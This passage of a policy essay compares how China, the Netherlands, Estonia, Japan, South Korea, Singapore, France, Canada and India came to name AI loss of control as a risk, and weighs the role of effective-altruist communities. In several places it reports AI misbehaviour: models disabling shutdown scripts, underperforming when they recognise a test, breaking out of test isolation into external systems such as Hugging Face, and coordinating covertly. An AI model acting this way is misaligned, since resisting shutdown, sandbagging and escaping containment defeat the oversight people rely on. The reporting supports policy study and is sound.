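Also in October 2023, Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which repeated the science ministry committee's call for AI to remain under human control. Weeks later a vice minister signed the Bletchley Declaration for China. Sheehan is cautious about reading much into the signature, because Chinese officials feared exclusion from international rule-making and the declaration required nothing new of them.

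Xi's initiative arguably counts as early attention because it was an official document that mentioned human control before the end of 2023. A stricter definition could exclude it because Xi did not describe how control might be lost. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) dates the first explicit loss-of-control scenario in a Chinese safety framework to September 2024, almost a year after Biden's executive order mentioned the risk. By the stricter definition, China followed the United States and Britain and could have been imitating them.

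In Britain, the heads of AI companies warned Sunak about the danger directly, whereas Sheehan finds that Chinese executives are less eager and less able to shape public debate, and that academics fill the advisory bodies. The Chinese record is therefore some evidence against the view that governments took up the subject only because company heads raised it. However, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that scholars still debate AI rules intensely but seem to have little effect on policy.

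### A safety institute without a laboratory

After Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes, some of China's leading AI thinkers wanted a counterpart. Singer and colleagues trace the first open sign of this to a panel at the Beijing Academy's conference in June 2024, where comments by Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, prompted several Chinese panellists to respond enthusiastically to the idea. In July the Communist Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety, in a passage that also covered disasters, food and drug safety, and biosecurity. The committee did not say which dangers it meant. An official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations, while a later article in the party's newspaper called for research on the "safety and controllability" of large models.

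Several groups then competed to become China's AI safety institute. Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who had signed the extinction statement, announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" and later led a separate institute for the city of Beijing. The national body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI summit. It brought together Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy, Shanghai AI Lab, research groups under the industry ministry and others. Fu Ying presented it as China's equivalent of the foreign AI safety institutes and said it had government support, but Singer and colleagues could not determine which ministry supported it.

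The Chinese association's launch document called for early warning thresholds for systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". In this respect the association was closer to the original British institute than many newer bodies were. When France and India announced their own institutes that January, neither mentioned the difficulty of controlling advanced AI.

But it had no apparent staff, research teams or budget of its own, and did not test models. Its website was only in English. Its English name put "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reversed them. Singer and colleagues conclude that its main job was to represent China abroad, and that the leadership probably backed it to gain a place in international discussions. They believe Yao, Xue and the other experts are sincerely worried. The association is therefore good evidence that concerned scientists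 had gained standing, but weak evidence that the party's leaders shared their fear.

### The frameworks and Xi's speech in Shanghai

After 2024, Chinese officials described loss of control in increasing detail. The main documents are three editions of an AI safety framework by TC260, a national committee that writes cybersecurity standards under the internet regulator's guidance.

| Date | Document | On human control | Status |
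|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Ethical norms | AI should always be under human control | Advisory |
| October 2023 | Xi's governance initiative | The same principle | Diplomatic statement |
| September 2024 | Safety framework 1.0 | Future AI might copy itself, seek power and compete with people for control | Guidance |
| September 2025 | Safety framework 2.0 | AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence first; "preventing loss of control" becomes a principle | Guidance |
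| May 2026 | Guidelines on AI agents | Developers should be able to detect and stop improper behaviour; users keep the final decision | Regulators' guidelines |
| September 2026 | Safety framework 3.0 | AI may improve itself faster than people can foresee or control | Guidance |

Senior leaders also began to discuss AI as a danger in its own right. In a speech at Davos, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang called unchecked competition in AI a "gray rhino", meaning a likely but neglected threat. He compared safety to the brakes that let a driver go fast, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI. In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, and the official summary mentioned "unprecedented risks" and the need for monitoring, warning and emergency response.

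In July 2026 Xi attended the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai for the first time and said that AI should "always remain under human control". His words were almost the same as in 2023, so his attendance is better evidence of rising priority than what he said. On 10 September the AI Safety in China newsletter reported that the AI regulator had flagged risks from loss of control and from AI's use in biology.

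TC260 published the third framework, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), four days later. It goes well beyond a general principle, describing models that disabled shutdown scripts to continue a task, models that deliberately performed worse when they recognised a test, and models that broke out of isolation and entered real external systems to improve their test scores. These cases come from industry reports, and the last closely resembles the incidents that American companies had disclosed. By then a Chinese official could find reasons for concern in the news without having read anything by a rationalist.

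The same TC260 document also calls innovation the "first priority" and counts foreign export controls among the risks to AI *anquan*, because they could cut off China's supply of chips. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that the state security minister, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI risks the day before the document appeared. He described six main risks, including a threat to the political regime. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) notes that TC260 also applies the phrase "loss of control" to knowledge of dangerous weapons, and that knowledge could spread even if every AI system obeyed its user.

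In November 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, published a report on AI safety. Its researchers ranked risks by severity, likelihood and how mature the technology was. According to AI Safety in China, they made loss of control from AGI a "medium-low priority" because they thought it extremely severe but unlikely in the near term. They still advised long-term monitoring. The British government took a similar position in its white paper of March 2023. The Chinese report came out before the escapes of 2026, which may have changed the researchers' estimate of the likelihood.

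### Duties, tests and money

None of the three frameworks is a law, but Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar, said in a television interview republished in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators could still use the third to judge companies. A Chinese company may take such a framework more seriously than a British company would take voluntary guidance, because the Chinese regulator has many other powers over it. The text does not indicate how often officials will apply the framework.

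China has moved slowly towards more general legislation. The State Council, China's cabinet, announced plans for an AI law in 2023, but later plans were vaguer. The clause on AI that lawmakers added to the Cybersecurity Law created no new binding duties for developers, according to AI Safety in China. Zhou Hui, a senior legal scholar, has proposed giving the State Council the power to suspend the development of AI that threatens human survival. He acknowledges that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether China needs a comprehensive law.

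Officials have been quicker to regulate present harms than loss of control. They have banned AI partners for minors (AI Safety in China, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*), while their concerns about autonomous agents mostly appear in guidelines and research reports. The courts may do more. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) describes a Supreme People's Court opinion that holds providers of generative AI services liable only if they were at fault. The official commentary adds that developers and providers owe more care when their AI is more autonomous. A company whose agent escaped might therefore have to pay for the damage, though the rule would not stop it from releasing the agent.

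Chinese organisations test models, but mostly for dangers other than loss of control. The industry ministry's think tank tested 15 open-source coding models for misuse and found that people without expertise could get working attack code from them in 32.7 per cent of attempts. The think tank's researchers observed that foreign evaluators concentrate more on frontier risks, and Chinese ones on whether models comply with domestic laws and values. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have signed domestic safety commitments modelled on an international set from 2024. Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI have also written a framework that requires tests for extreme risks before release, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, but it is not a national law.

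Concordia AI runs its own tests of models for loss of control. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Britain's institute has also examined Chinese models. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a British test environment. Some of the most direct evidence about whether Chinese AI can escape control has therefore come from a small organisation with links to effective altruism and from a foreign government.

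Funding also differs greatly. Britain's institute has its own budget and technical staff, while the Chinese association had neither when Singer and colleagues studied it in 2025. Some of the association's member institutes have plenty of money for general AI research, so this comparison understates what Chinese scientists could do. But it suggests that China did not accompany its official statements about control with dedicated spending of the kind Britain began in 2023.

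### Talks with Washington

China and the United States were already discussing human control of AI before Trump returned to office. In 2024 Xi and Biden agreed that people must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. This commitment is narrower than keeping control of AI in general, because a state can keep AI away from its missiles and still lose control of it elsewhere. One analyst told Axios (*Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails*, 2026) that Beijing had used the Biden-era AI talks mainly to learn about the United States and had often sent diplomats without technical expertise.

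Before Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, a group of American experts went to China specifically to discuss loss of control, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing*. The two governments then started a dialogue on AI, but with a different focus. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they were working on a protocol to keep the most capable models away from non-state actors, according to ClawdBytes (2026). Terrorists and criminals are easier for rivals to discuss, because each government can oppose them without admitting that it might lose control of its own systems. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* likewise expected early measures to address cyberattacks and biological misuse, and only potentially loss of control.

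Chinese concern about control has not made Beijing willing to slow down. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" that would include China. In *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told The News International that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. China's leaders also fear falling further behind the United States, so they could refuse a pause even if they believed that AI might escape control. Their refusal is therefore weak evidence that their warnings are insincere. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a speaker suggested that before the announcement of Mythos that spring, the government had raised AI safety for discussion but had not settled on a position.

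### Ideas from abroad

China would be a counterexample to the claim that the communities were necessary if its officials had become concerned about loss of control independently, but they probably did not. Gao and Huang's argument closely resembles the one in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which has a chapter called "Is the default outcome doom?" and had been available in Chinese since 2015. They could have taken the argument from elsewhere, since the mathematician I. J. Good had described an intelligence explosion in 1965 and researchers in many countries were debating the idea by 2021.

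Effective altruists also helped directly with some translations. EA Forum contributor gpcn reports that people working on China and the movement's priorities supported Chinese editions of Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, a book about keeping AI under human control. Computer scientists respect Russell for his textbook, so Chinese readers could take his warning seriously without knowing about effective altruism.

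Later, Chinese scientists met people from the communities in person or signed documents alongside them. Singer and colleagues say that the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit legitimised AI safety as a possible policy priority in China. The statement's publisher depended mainly on funding from Open Philanthropy. In November 2025 Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who had welcomed the British white paper, led a report for the World Internet Conference on threats to human survival from AI. China's internet regulator organises the conference, but official summaries of it barely mentioned AI.

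Concordia AI is the clearest local link to effective altruism. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, co-wrote the 2018 guide with Todd. One of its staff helped write the international report on AI safety that came out of Bletchley, and in 2025 Concordia AI helped organise a meetup alongside an effective altruist conference in Singapore. Its work closely resembles the strategy that 80,000 Hours recommended, in which a few people with good connections to Chinese experts would do more than a large movement. Its staff are not necessarily all effective altruists, and most of the influence of such an organisation would not show up in a count of members.

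Even so, Concordia AI's work does not fully explain official concern. The scientists who persuaded officials had their own authority and access. Yao had spent thirty years at American universities and could follow a debate in English without an intermediary. Public alarm is an unlikely explanation, given how favourably Chinese respondents viewed AI in the poll David Sacks cited. The government already wanted firm control over technology, which may also have made it easier for officials to accept the idea that losing control of AI was a risk.

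China is therefore strong evidence against the claim that a government needs a large local community before it will name loss of control as a risk. It is much weaker evidence that the communities' ideas weren't needed anywhere, because Chinese scientists could get those ideas from books and foreign colleagues. The contrast with Britain in spending and testing may mean that a larger community matters more for building an institute than for getting the risk mentioned in a policy document. But China's leaders had other reasons not to build an institute, such as wanting to catch up with the United States, and they might have made the same choice even with thousands of effective altruists in Beijing.

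## Other governments compared: does a larger community mean earlier attention?

China's example leaves open whether a larger community brings earlier official attention. A comparison of rich countries suggests that it does not, since those with the most members per head did not act first. Estonia and the Netherlands have more members per head than Britain but no safety institute, while Japan, with very few members, opened one just over three months after Britain did.

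### Coding eleven countries

The table below compares nine governments with the British and American ones. Some of the answers depend on the rules used to fill it in.

- **Density** is the number of respondents to the 2024 effective altruism survey per million residents. Exact shares are missing for five countries, so the table gives ceilings. France and Switzerland must each have had fewer respondents than the Netherlands, which came fourth. The ceilings for Japan, South Korea and Singapore come from regional totals in *EA Survey 2024*. About 20 per cent of respondents lived outside Europe and the United States. Canada and Australia account for 8.7 points of that and poorer countries for about 7, which leaves roughly 90 people in all the other rich countries combined.
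- **Laboratory** is "leading" if a company among the world's best in 2023 had its main research base in the country. It is "second tier" if some other home-grown company signed the safety commitments that AI developers made at the Seoul summit in May 2024.
- **First national text** means a government's own document that describes AI acting outside human direction. Joint declarations do not count. Ten of these eleven countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, so counting it would make almost all of them early.
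- **Unknown** means missing data. It does not mean that the government did nothing.

| Country | Respondents per million | Laboratory | First national text | Safety institute | Tests for loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 4.1 | Leading | September 2021, one passage | November 2023; £66m a year | Yes |
| United States | 2.1 | Leading | October 2023 | November 2023; about $10m in 2026 | Unclear since 2025 |
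| Estonia | 28 | None | Unknown | None known | No institute |
| Netherlands | 6.7 | None | January 2024, one sentence | Under study | No institute |
| Canada | 2.4 | Second tier (Cohere) | Unknown | November 2024; C$10m a year | Funds alignment research; own tests unknown |
| Germany | 1.7 | None | Unknown | Reported; date and budget unknown | Unknown |
| Switzerland | Below 13 | None | Unknown | None known | No institute |
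| France | Below 1.8 | Second tier (Mistral) | Unknown | January 2025; budget unknown | Unknown |
| South Korea | Below 1.7 | Second tier (Naver, Samsung) | November 2024 | November 2024; 10–20bn won a year | Unknown |
| Singapore | Below 15 | None | By July 2026 | May 2024, by renaming; S$10m a year | Unknown |
| Japan | Below 0.7 | None | Unknown | February 2024; budget unknown | Not a heading in its 2024 guide |

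Britain's budget stands out. The highest known figure among the other nine, the top of South Korea's range, is about a sixth of it.

The ceilings for Switzerland and Singapore are too loose to be much use. Singapore would need only thirteen respondents to match the United States in respondent density, and numbers that small can't support a ranking. Germany's entry is based on a remark by the Dutch prime minister, who named it among the countries that already have an institute.

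### The Netherlands: three years behind Britain

Dutch MPs voted in April 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, to ask the government for its view of the new AI products. The cabinet answered on 17 January 2024. The Government of the Netherlands' *Cover letter for the (government-wide) vision on generative AI* (2024) discusses bias, disinformation, jobs, market power, reliance on foreign companies and energy use, but not losing control of AI. In the vision itself, ministers wrote a sentence on the subject under the risk of accidents, saying that AI systems might come to pursue goals more or less autonomously in a harmful way. They added that AI might also learn to make far fewer mistakes than people.

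The Dutch government missed the cutoff for early attention by only 17 days, so the content of its document matters more than the date. One sentence in a long document is about as much as the British government had offered in 2021, and nothing followed from that for some time. Members of one party in the Dutch lower house found the passage on artificial general intelligence "not very concrete" and asked whether a strategy would follow (Tweede Kamer, 2024).

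The first proper Dutch assessment was *Versterkte dreigingen in een wereld vol kunstmatige intelligentie*, published in December 2024 by the two intelligence services, AIVD and MIVD, and the national counterterrorism coordinator, NCTV. It describes two ways in which AI might gain control over people. People might hand over more and more important decisions, or AI systems might try to extend their own influence. The agencies noted that control would become harder if systems could survive on their own, copy themselves and modify themselves. They wrote that no existing system could do this, although recent research had found new models carrying out some of the relevant tasks. They concluded that the danger was not yet a threat to national security and that the chance of its becoming one was "very small". They expected people with bad intentions to be the main problem for the coming years.

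These officials had considered the argument and set it aside, much as the British government had in its white paper of March 2023. That counts against the idea that governments ignore loss of control mainly because nobody has explained it to them.

Dutch policy stayed on that course until the autumn of 2026. The Government of the Netherlands' *International strategy for safe and responsible AI transition* (2026), published in July, listed the shared risks as dependence on foreign suppliers, criminals and hostile states, and disinformation. In June, MPs had asked for a timetable of decisions on AI, including decisions on a research institute, an AI safety institute and a new innovation agency (Tweede Kamer, 2026).

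Then several things happened within ten days:

- On 17 September Rob Jetten, the prime minister, backed a proposal for an institute from Laurens Dassen, leader of the small pro-European party Volt. Nieuws.nl's *Jetten wil ook AI-veiligheidsinstituut in Nederland* (2026) reported that he would prefer to build it with France, Britain and Germany.
- A week later seven Dutch security and law enforcement bodies called for urgent action on AI. Their statement, AIVD's *AI versnelt de dreiging* (2026), was about cyberattacks.
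- On 25 September Peter Nicolaï, a senator for the Party for the Animals, asked whether that year's incidents had changed the judgement of December 2024. In the questions, Nicolaï (2026), in *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, referred to OpenAI agents that broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face.
- On 26 September Dassen said that the cabinet still showed too little urgency, after news that OpenAI's models had tried to break into American government websites. According to EenVandaag's *AI doet steeds meer uit zichzelf* (2026), politicians had waved his worries away the week before.

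The last report seems to conflict with Jetten's support for the institute, but Jetten probably liked the proposal without sharing the alarm behind it. *Cabinet sets out AI plan, seeks partners beyond US and China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that by November the cabinet was still only exploring an institute modelled on Britain's, with an advisory report due in December. Dassen called the cabinet's new AI plan "a toothless tiger". The only sum in it was €120 million that the cabinet had already set aside for a European project.

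Nicolaï's footnotes suggest how the worry reached The Hague. He cited a Dutch newspaper's interview with Yoshua Bengio, the same paper's report on Anthropic's call to slow down, and an investigation by METR and Redwood Research of the Hugging Face attack. METR is the testing group formerly called ARC Evals, and both it and Redwood developed within the American communities. The Dutch senator was thus relying partly on work the communities had done in California, and the number of effective altruists in Amsterdam played no obvious part.

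Dutch members may also be less inclined to press the government about AI. *EA Survey 2024* found that they were less engaged in the movement than British members and leaned less towards long-term causes. But Elsey and Moss call these differences in cause preference quite small, so they cannot explain a three-year delay.

### Estonia and the pull of Brussels

Estonia is a more extreme case but less informative. Most of its roughly 39 respondents probably did not join because of AI, since Richard Annilo told OscarD that newcomers to the group's introductory course already knew about animal welfare and global health. Estonia's best-known AI programme gives secondary school pupils access to chatbots. Jaan Tallinn has spent most of his money and effort abroad.

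Cost alone would rule out an Estonian copy of the British institute. At £66 million a year, it would cost about £47 per Estonian, compared with less than £1 per Briton. But cost does not justify leaving the risk out of policy documents, since naming it there costs almost nothing.

EU membership gives both countries a further reason to do less themselves. The EU's AI Office, founded in 2024, can demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models and test the models itself, so a small member state can reasonably leave the work to Brussels. The EU's AI Act, which applies in every member state, also mentions the concern about control. Its preamble lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the dangers that international approaches had identified. The phrase comes from the Bletchley Declaration, a text drafted for a British summit that Estonia did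 not attend in its own right.

The two cases refute the simple rule that more members per head means earlier attention, but they don't show that communities have no effect. A dense community may have little to influence in a country that has no leading laboratory and whose government can leave the subject to the EU. Australia is another counterexample to the rule. It is English-speaking, works closely with British and American intelligence, and has about three respondents per million people, more than the United States, yet its government announced an institute only in November 2025.

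### Japan, South Korea and Singapore

All three Asian governments had founded or announced institutes by May 2024. In each case, the initiative came from ministers or regulators taking part in the diplomacy around Bletchley.

Japan chaired the G7 group of rich democracies in 2023, and its prime minister, Fumio Kishida, used the position to start talks on rules for advanced AI. The G7 published a code of conduct for developers on 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit. The code's list of risks for companies to look for included models that might "self-replicate". American companies had used that term in their July promises, probably because of the Alignment Research Center's tests. If the term reached the G7 that way, an idea from the communities entered a document negotiated under a Japanese chair, even though the communities' few Japanese members had almost no part in it.

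Kishida announced the Japanese institute in December 2023, after Britain and the United States had announced theirs, and it opened the following February. It belongs to an agency that promotes information technology and had about 23 staff in its early days. Its director, Akiko Murakami, came from IBM Japan and an insurance company. Its September 2024 guide to evaluating AI has ten headings, including harmful output, privacy, fairness and robustness, but not loss of control. Japan therefore quickly set up an institute modelled on Britain's but left out much of what the communities cared about.

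South Korea responded even more directly to the Bletchley summit, where it had agreed to host the next one. On the second day of that next summit, 22 May 2024, its science minister said that Korea would set up a centre for AI safety research and join an international network. The institute opened in November inside a state electronics laboratory, with plans for at least 30 staff. At the launch, the ministry listed technical limitations, misuse and possible loss of control over AI among the risks it would address. This was a clearer statement than the Dutch government had made by then, although South Korea had at most a quarter as many community members per head as the Netherlands.

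Singapore made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its national AI safety institute in May 2024. The government had funded the centre in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release, but its original subject was trust in digital technology, so that funding is not evidence of early concern about loss of control. Dating the institute from the 2022 funding would make Singapore the earliest of the eleven countries, ahead of Britain.

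Singapore later went further than its neighbours by bringing scientists together in 2025 and 2026 to agree on priorities for safety research. The second meeting produced *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with a section on assessing the risk of losing control. Bengio and colleagues warn that some models undermine control, for instance by recognising a test and behaving differently, and that this is already a major obstacle to testing them.

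The communities' role is visible here. Three of the seven writing coordinators and three of the seven secretariat members came from the Future of Life Institute or Concordia AI. The other four secretariat members worked for Singapore's media and technology regulator. The listed contributors include Tallinn, a member of ControlAI's staff and four people connected with a local group, the Singapore AI Safety Hub. They all took part as individuals, alongside employees of OpenAI, Huawei and the Korean and Japanese institutes.

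This is good evidence that people from the communities helped write a government-sponsored document. Most of them came from abroad, so it does little to show that a local community created Singapore's interest. Singapore wanted to be a place where American and Chinese scientists could meet, and it invited the people who had worked on the subject longest.

### The Seoul guest list

Leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted a declaration at the Seoul summit and agreed to link their safety institutes in a network. A longer list of countries sent ministers, who adopted a weaker statement the next day. Setting the nine comparison countries against these two lists gives a much tidier result than density does:

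| Part in the Seoul summit | Countries | Institute by January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the leaders' declaration | Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Singapore, South Korea | Five of six; Germany unknown |
| Signed only the ministers' statement | Netherlands, Switzerland | None known |
| Signed neither | Estonia | None known |

If Germany had no institute then, the probability that all five would fall among the six leaders' countries by chance would be about one in 21. The guest list was the G7 plus Australia, Singapore and the Korean hosts, so it mostly reflects which governments Britain and the United States regard as close partners. Being invited did not by itself cause governments to found institutes, and some had decided to do so before they came. Even so, diplomatic ties predict which governments founded an institute, unlike the number of effective altruists per head.

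The timing of the network's first meeting, held in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, fits this reading. Canada opened its institute about a week before the meeting and South Korea about a week after. Governments that want to attend a meeting of institutes have a reason to found one, whether or not they worry about losing control of AI.

Joining the network has not committed any member to work on loss of control. When members tested AI agents together in July 2025, they looked mainly at leaks of sensitive information and at cybersecurity. In December 2025 they renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety", and Britain became its coordinator.

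### France: a national champion and a famous sceptic

France had much of what Britain had in 2023, including excellent universities, a president who often talked about technology, and a promising AI company, Mistral. Former DeepMind and Meta researchers founded Mistral in Paris that spring, and it quickly became Europe's best-known developer of language models. Yet French leaders came to treat the fear of losing control of AI as a distraction from catching up.

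Their advisers help to explain this. In September 2023 the French government appointed a commission on AI whose members included Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for the work behind modern AI, and he has called the idea that AI threatens humanity ridiculous. He knew the arguments for it, having publicly debated Bengio and Max Tegmark on the question in Toronto in June 2023. The commission's report, published in March 2024, warned against both too much pessimism and too much optimism, and mainly called for investment.

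Commercial interests pushed in the same direction. In November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for large general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder in it, had lobbied against strict rules. In Britain, the head of DeepMind, the country's leading AI company, took the risk of losing control of AI seriously, and DeepMind's founders had early ties to the rationalists that Mistral's founders lacked. Through such ties, the communities could matter even in a country where they have few members, but two companies are hardly enough to establish this.

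France hosted the third summit in the series in February 2025 and changed its purpose. It replaced the British name, AI Safety Summit, with AI Action Summit and spread the programme over work, culture, innovation, AI in the public interest and international governance. Safety was part of a theme called trust. President Emmanuel Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion of mostly private investment. Bengio's international report on AI safety was ready for the summit but did not set its agenda.

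The United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice-President Vance wanted less talk of safety and regulation, while the British government complained that the text had too little on national security and global governance. India hosted the following summit under the name AI Impact Summit, so the change of emphasis continued after France's turn as host.

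France created its own institute, INESIA, on 31 January 2025, ten days before the Paris summit. It joins up existing state bodies, including the cybersecurity agency ANSSI and the computer science institute Inria, and has no separate legal status. The founding announcement did not mention control of advanced AI, and later work has covered more conventional subjects. ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA* reports that the institute has presented work on what AI means for the security of critical information systems, a standard subject for a cybersecurity agency. LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026) describes a new €13.5 million Inria programme to assess whether AI systems are safe and reliable. This research could cover loss of control, but it may equally concentrate on errors in ordinary use.

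France does have organisations concerned about AI catastrophe. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris trains students and briefs officials, and in 2025 it helped organise an international appeal for "red lines" that AI must never cross. SaferAI, which rates companies' safety practices, had two people among the contributors to the Singapore agenda. These groups are young. At least a third of French respondents to the effective altruism survey, one of the highest shares of any country, were students, who rarely sit on government commissions.

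The French case is consistent with the view that communities matter, since France has few members and its government took little interest in loss of control. It is also consistent with ministers listening to the country's most eminent scientist and most promising company. If LeCun had agreed with Hinton, the French commission might have written a different report even if Paris had no more effective altruists.

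### Canada: Bengio, Hinton and a modest institute

Canada should be a good test of whether eminent scientists are enough to draw a government's attention to AI loss of control. Bengio works in Montreal and Hinton in Toronto. The Canadian government had supported their research for many years before it became fashionable, and Bengio sat on its advisory council on AI. Both began warning the public in the spring of 2023. If famous scientists at home were enough, the Canadian government should have acted at least as soon as the British government.

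Canada moved later and spent less. In September 2023 its government published a voluntary code for companies that make generative AI. One of the code's principles was human oversight, but officials used this to mean monitoring how people use a system after its release, so the code does not count as naming loss of control. Funding for an institute came in April 2024, five months after the Bletchley summit. The institute got C$50 million over five years, about 2 per cent of a C$2.4 billion package that was mostly for computing power.

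Canada's institute does take an interest in loss of control. In July 2025 it joined Britain's in funding alignment research, which neither Japan's nor France's is known to have done. Bengio's presence in Canada may be the reason. But Canada also has 2.4 effective altruists per million people, slightly more than the United States, and they would also have wanted this research funded.

Bengio also has some ties to the communities. Open Philanthropy gave his Montreal institute $2.4 million for safety research in 2017, and in 2025 it and Tallinn were among the first donors to LawZero, his non-profit for building safer AI. The 2017 grant came six years before he raised the alarm, and he has said that ChatGPT made him take the danger seriously. The grant may have kept the subject in front of him and his students, but it did not persuade him on its own. Hinton has no known tie of this kind, so he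 is a better example of a scientist who reached the same worry independently.

The two men had their greatest influence outside Canada, especially on the Bletchley summit and the report that followed it. Counting eminent scientists by country therefore has the same weakness as counting effective altruists by country, because a government can listen to people who live elsewhere.

### What eleven cases can settle

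The Netherlands and Estonia refute the claim that a denser community always means earlier attention. South Korea, which has few community members, named loss of control when it founded an institute, but it did so a year after the Bletchley summit and perhaps because of it. Canada shows that famous scientists, the English language, wealth and a fair number of effective altruists are not enough together to guarantee early attention.

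Finding out what did cause early attention is much harder. Only two of the eleven governments, the British and American, clearly met the test by the end of 2023, and their countries also have the largest total numbers of effective altruists. There are 55 possible pairs among eleven countries, so an exact match would occur by chance less than 2 per cent of the time. But these are also the only two of the eleven with a leading laboratory, so the presence of a laboratory fits the outcome equally well, as would any other feature that only they share. Adding more countries that lack both a large community and a leading laboratory would not help separate these explanations.

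Two early cases are too few for a statistical model to separate the effects of density, laboratories, wealth, alliances and language. Its estimates would depend almost entirely on which countries it included and how someone had coded a sentence like the Dutch one.

The later cases provide less evidence than they seem to, because those governments were partly copying Britain and the United States. If the communities helped bring about the British institute, they also indirectly influenced every government that copied it, including those of countries where they have hardly any members, and a comparison by country would miss that influence.

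The comparison lacks its most useful case, a country that acted before Bletchley and had either a large community but no leading laboratory, or a leading laboratory but almost no community. China comes closest to the second description, but Xi's statement of October 2023 was too general to settle the question.

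## Countries with almost no such community

A government can take up loss of control without a sizeable local community or a leading laboratory, both of which most countries lack. In November 2025 an Indian government committee named loss of control as one of six main risks from AI, although India has hardly any effective altruists and mostly uses models that foreign companies built.

*EA Survey 2024* had at most about 0.05 respondents per million people in India, the same upper limit as in China. It had few or no respondents in Africa and the Middle East.

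### How loss of control got into India's guidelines

India's IT ministry appointed the committee in July 2025 to write national guidance on AI. Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, chaired it. Most of the other ten members were officials or government advisers. The others included a technology lawyer and a co-founder of a software industry think tank. None has a known tie to effective altruism.

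The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) warned that AI systems can develop unpredictably. They called for people to review important decisions before they took effect, and suggested automatic circuit breakers where machines act too fast for that, as in high-speed share trading. They also warned that advanced systems might set up covert ways of communicating and work together, causing "disruptive loss of control". The following summer about 1,200 AI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages during a test, and some 700 of them broke into Hugging Face.

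The committee gave the risk little weight. A ten-point overview near the front of the guidelines repeated the other five risks but left out loss of control. The committee told regulators to prioritize "real and present harm", thought a separate AI law unnecessary for now, and adopted "Innovation over Restraint" as one of its seven principles.

The committee's list of risks probably came from within India. Amlan Mohanty, a committee member, had earlier written a paper for CeRAI, a centre for responsible AI at IIT Madras. The paper, on self-regulation, listed malicious use, discrimination, systemic risks, loss of control and threats to national security. The committee used the same five in the same order and added failures of transparency.

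Some of the committee's supporting material came from abroad. Its first reference is to a survey of AI researchers led by Katja Grace, whose organisation, AI Impacts, grew out of the Californian rationalist community. On loss of control, it cited a RAND report, Somani, Friedman and colleagues' *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025). Open Philanthropy has funded RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, but that does not show that it paid for this report. Ravindran had also been India's nominee on the panel advising Yoshua Bengio's International AI Safety Report, so he would have met the argument there even without reading anything by an effective altruist.

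The Indian committee took only part of RAND's advice. Somani and colleagues wanted governments to agree on criteria for detecting a loss of control and to consider making companies report incidents. They also pointed out that nobody had set a threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. The committee proposed a national database of AI incidents, but wanted organisations to report to it voluntarily and without fear of penalties. It treated loss of control mainly as a matter of good engineering in banks, power grids and other sensitive settings.

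### An institute that awards projects

The Indian government announced a safety institute in January 2025, a few weeks after telling parliament that it had consulted companies, academics, civil society and international bodies about one (Rajya Sabha (2024)). Under the plan in IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), universities and companies would join a central hub and take on individual projects. Britain's institute instead employs its own testers.

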